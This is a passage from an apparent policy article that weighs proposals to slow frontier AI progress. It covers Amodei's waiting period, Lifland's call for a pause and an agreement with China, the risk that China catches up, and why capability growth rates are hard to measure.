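Other critics think rate limits are far too weak. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where he thinks the driver needs to stop. He had compared Amodei's September essay to an offer to slow to 50. After learning of the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

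Lifland and his colleagues welcome the waiting period as a first step, but they want to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an agreement with China. If China were determined to race regardless, they would resume research as slowly as they could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says, though, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Like Karnofsky, he thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, so they could make better use of extra time.

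The main disagreement is about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could make a large difference, while Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years. To gain ten years over five doublings, a rate limit would have to stretch the doubling time from 3.6 months to nearly 28. A limit that strict would be close to a pause and would raise the same worry about countries that did not adopt it.

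### Competition with China

Suppose a Chinese developer is six months behind the American leaders and keeps doubling its models' capabilities every 3.6 months. If the leaders slow to a doubling every seven months, the Chinese developer will catch up in about a year. A rate limit in one country can therefore slow AI progress for only a limited time unless other countries slow down too.

This calculation assumes that the follower's speed does not depend on the leader's. But developers who are behind learn from the leaders' published methods and can train on answers from the leaders' models, so if the leaders slowed down, the followers would probably slow somewhat too. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that it can restrain China in other ways. Amodei supports three bills for that purpose.

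Lifland agrees that the lead leaves some room, but not the many years he thinks are necessary, so he puts great weight on an agreement. IFP recommends that the US government use its existing talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify them. The two countries have also agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. These steps are far from a shared speed limit, but some of the preparation would be useful even if the countries never agree on one.

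### Measuring a rate

Growth is harder to measure than size because it takes two measurements, and an error in either one affects the result. Over one quarter, capabilities grow by 78% if they double every 3.6 months and by 35% if they double every seven months. An error of about a third in one test could make one rate look like the other, and current estimates of time horizons are often less accurate than that.

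This is probably why none of the detailed proposals limits the growth rate directly. Amodei would count days, Dean and Larsen would count chip-hours, and Pachocki would measure how well models predict text. A regulator can check days and chip-hours without defining intelligence, but nobody knows precisely how much each extra week of waiting or each percentage point cut in compute would slow progress. Better algorithms could also make up for part of the lost compute.

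Amodei is less enthusiastic than Lifland about limiting the compute for AI research. He puts more weight on blocking the training or use of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. That would bring back the disputes over ambiguous tests that complicated Anthropic's own policy. Lifland still thinks the government should have the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to judge their own risks. But he expects bitter arguments over individual decisions.

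A regulator could start with limits on waiting times or compute and adjust them as evidence came in, but the evidence would come slowly. Over a year, capabilities would grow tenfold at the faster rate and a little more than threefold at the slower one, a difference large enough to show up even in imprecise tests. If the limits had no effect, however, the regulator would learn this only after the tenfold increase.
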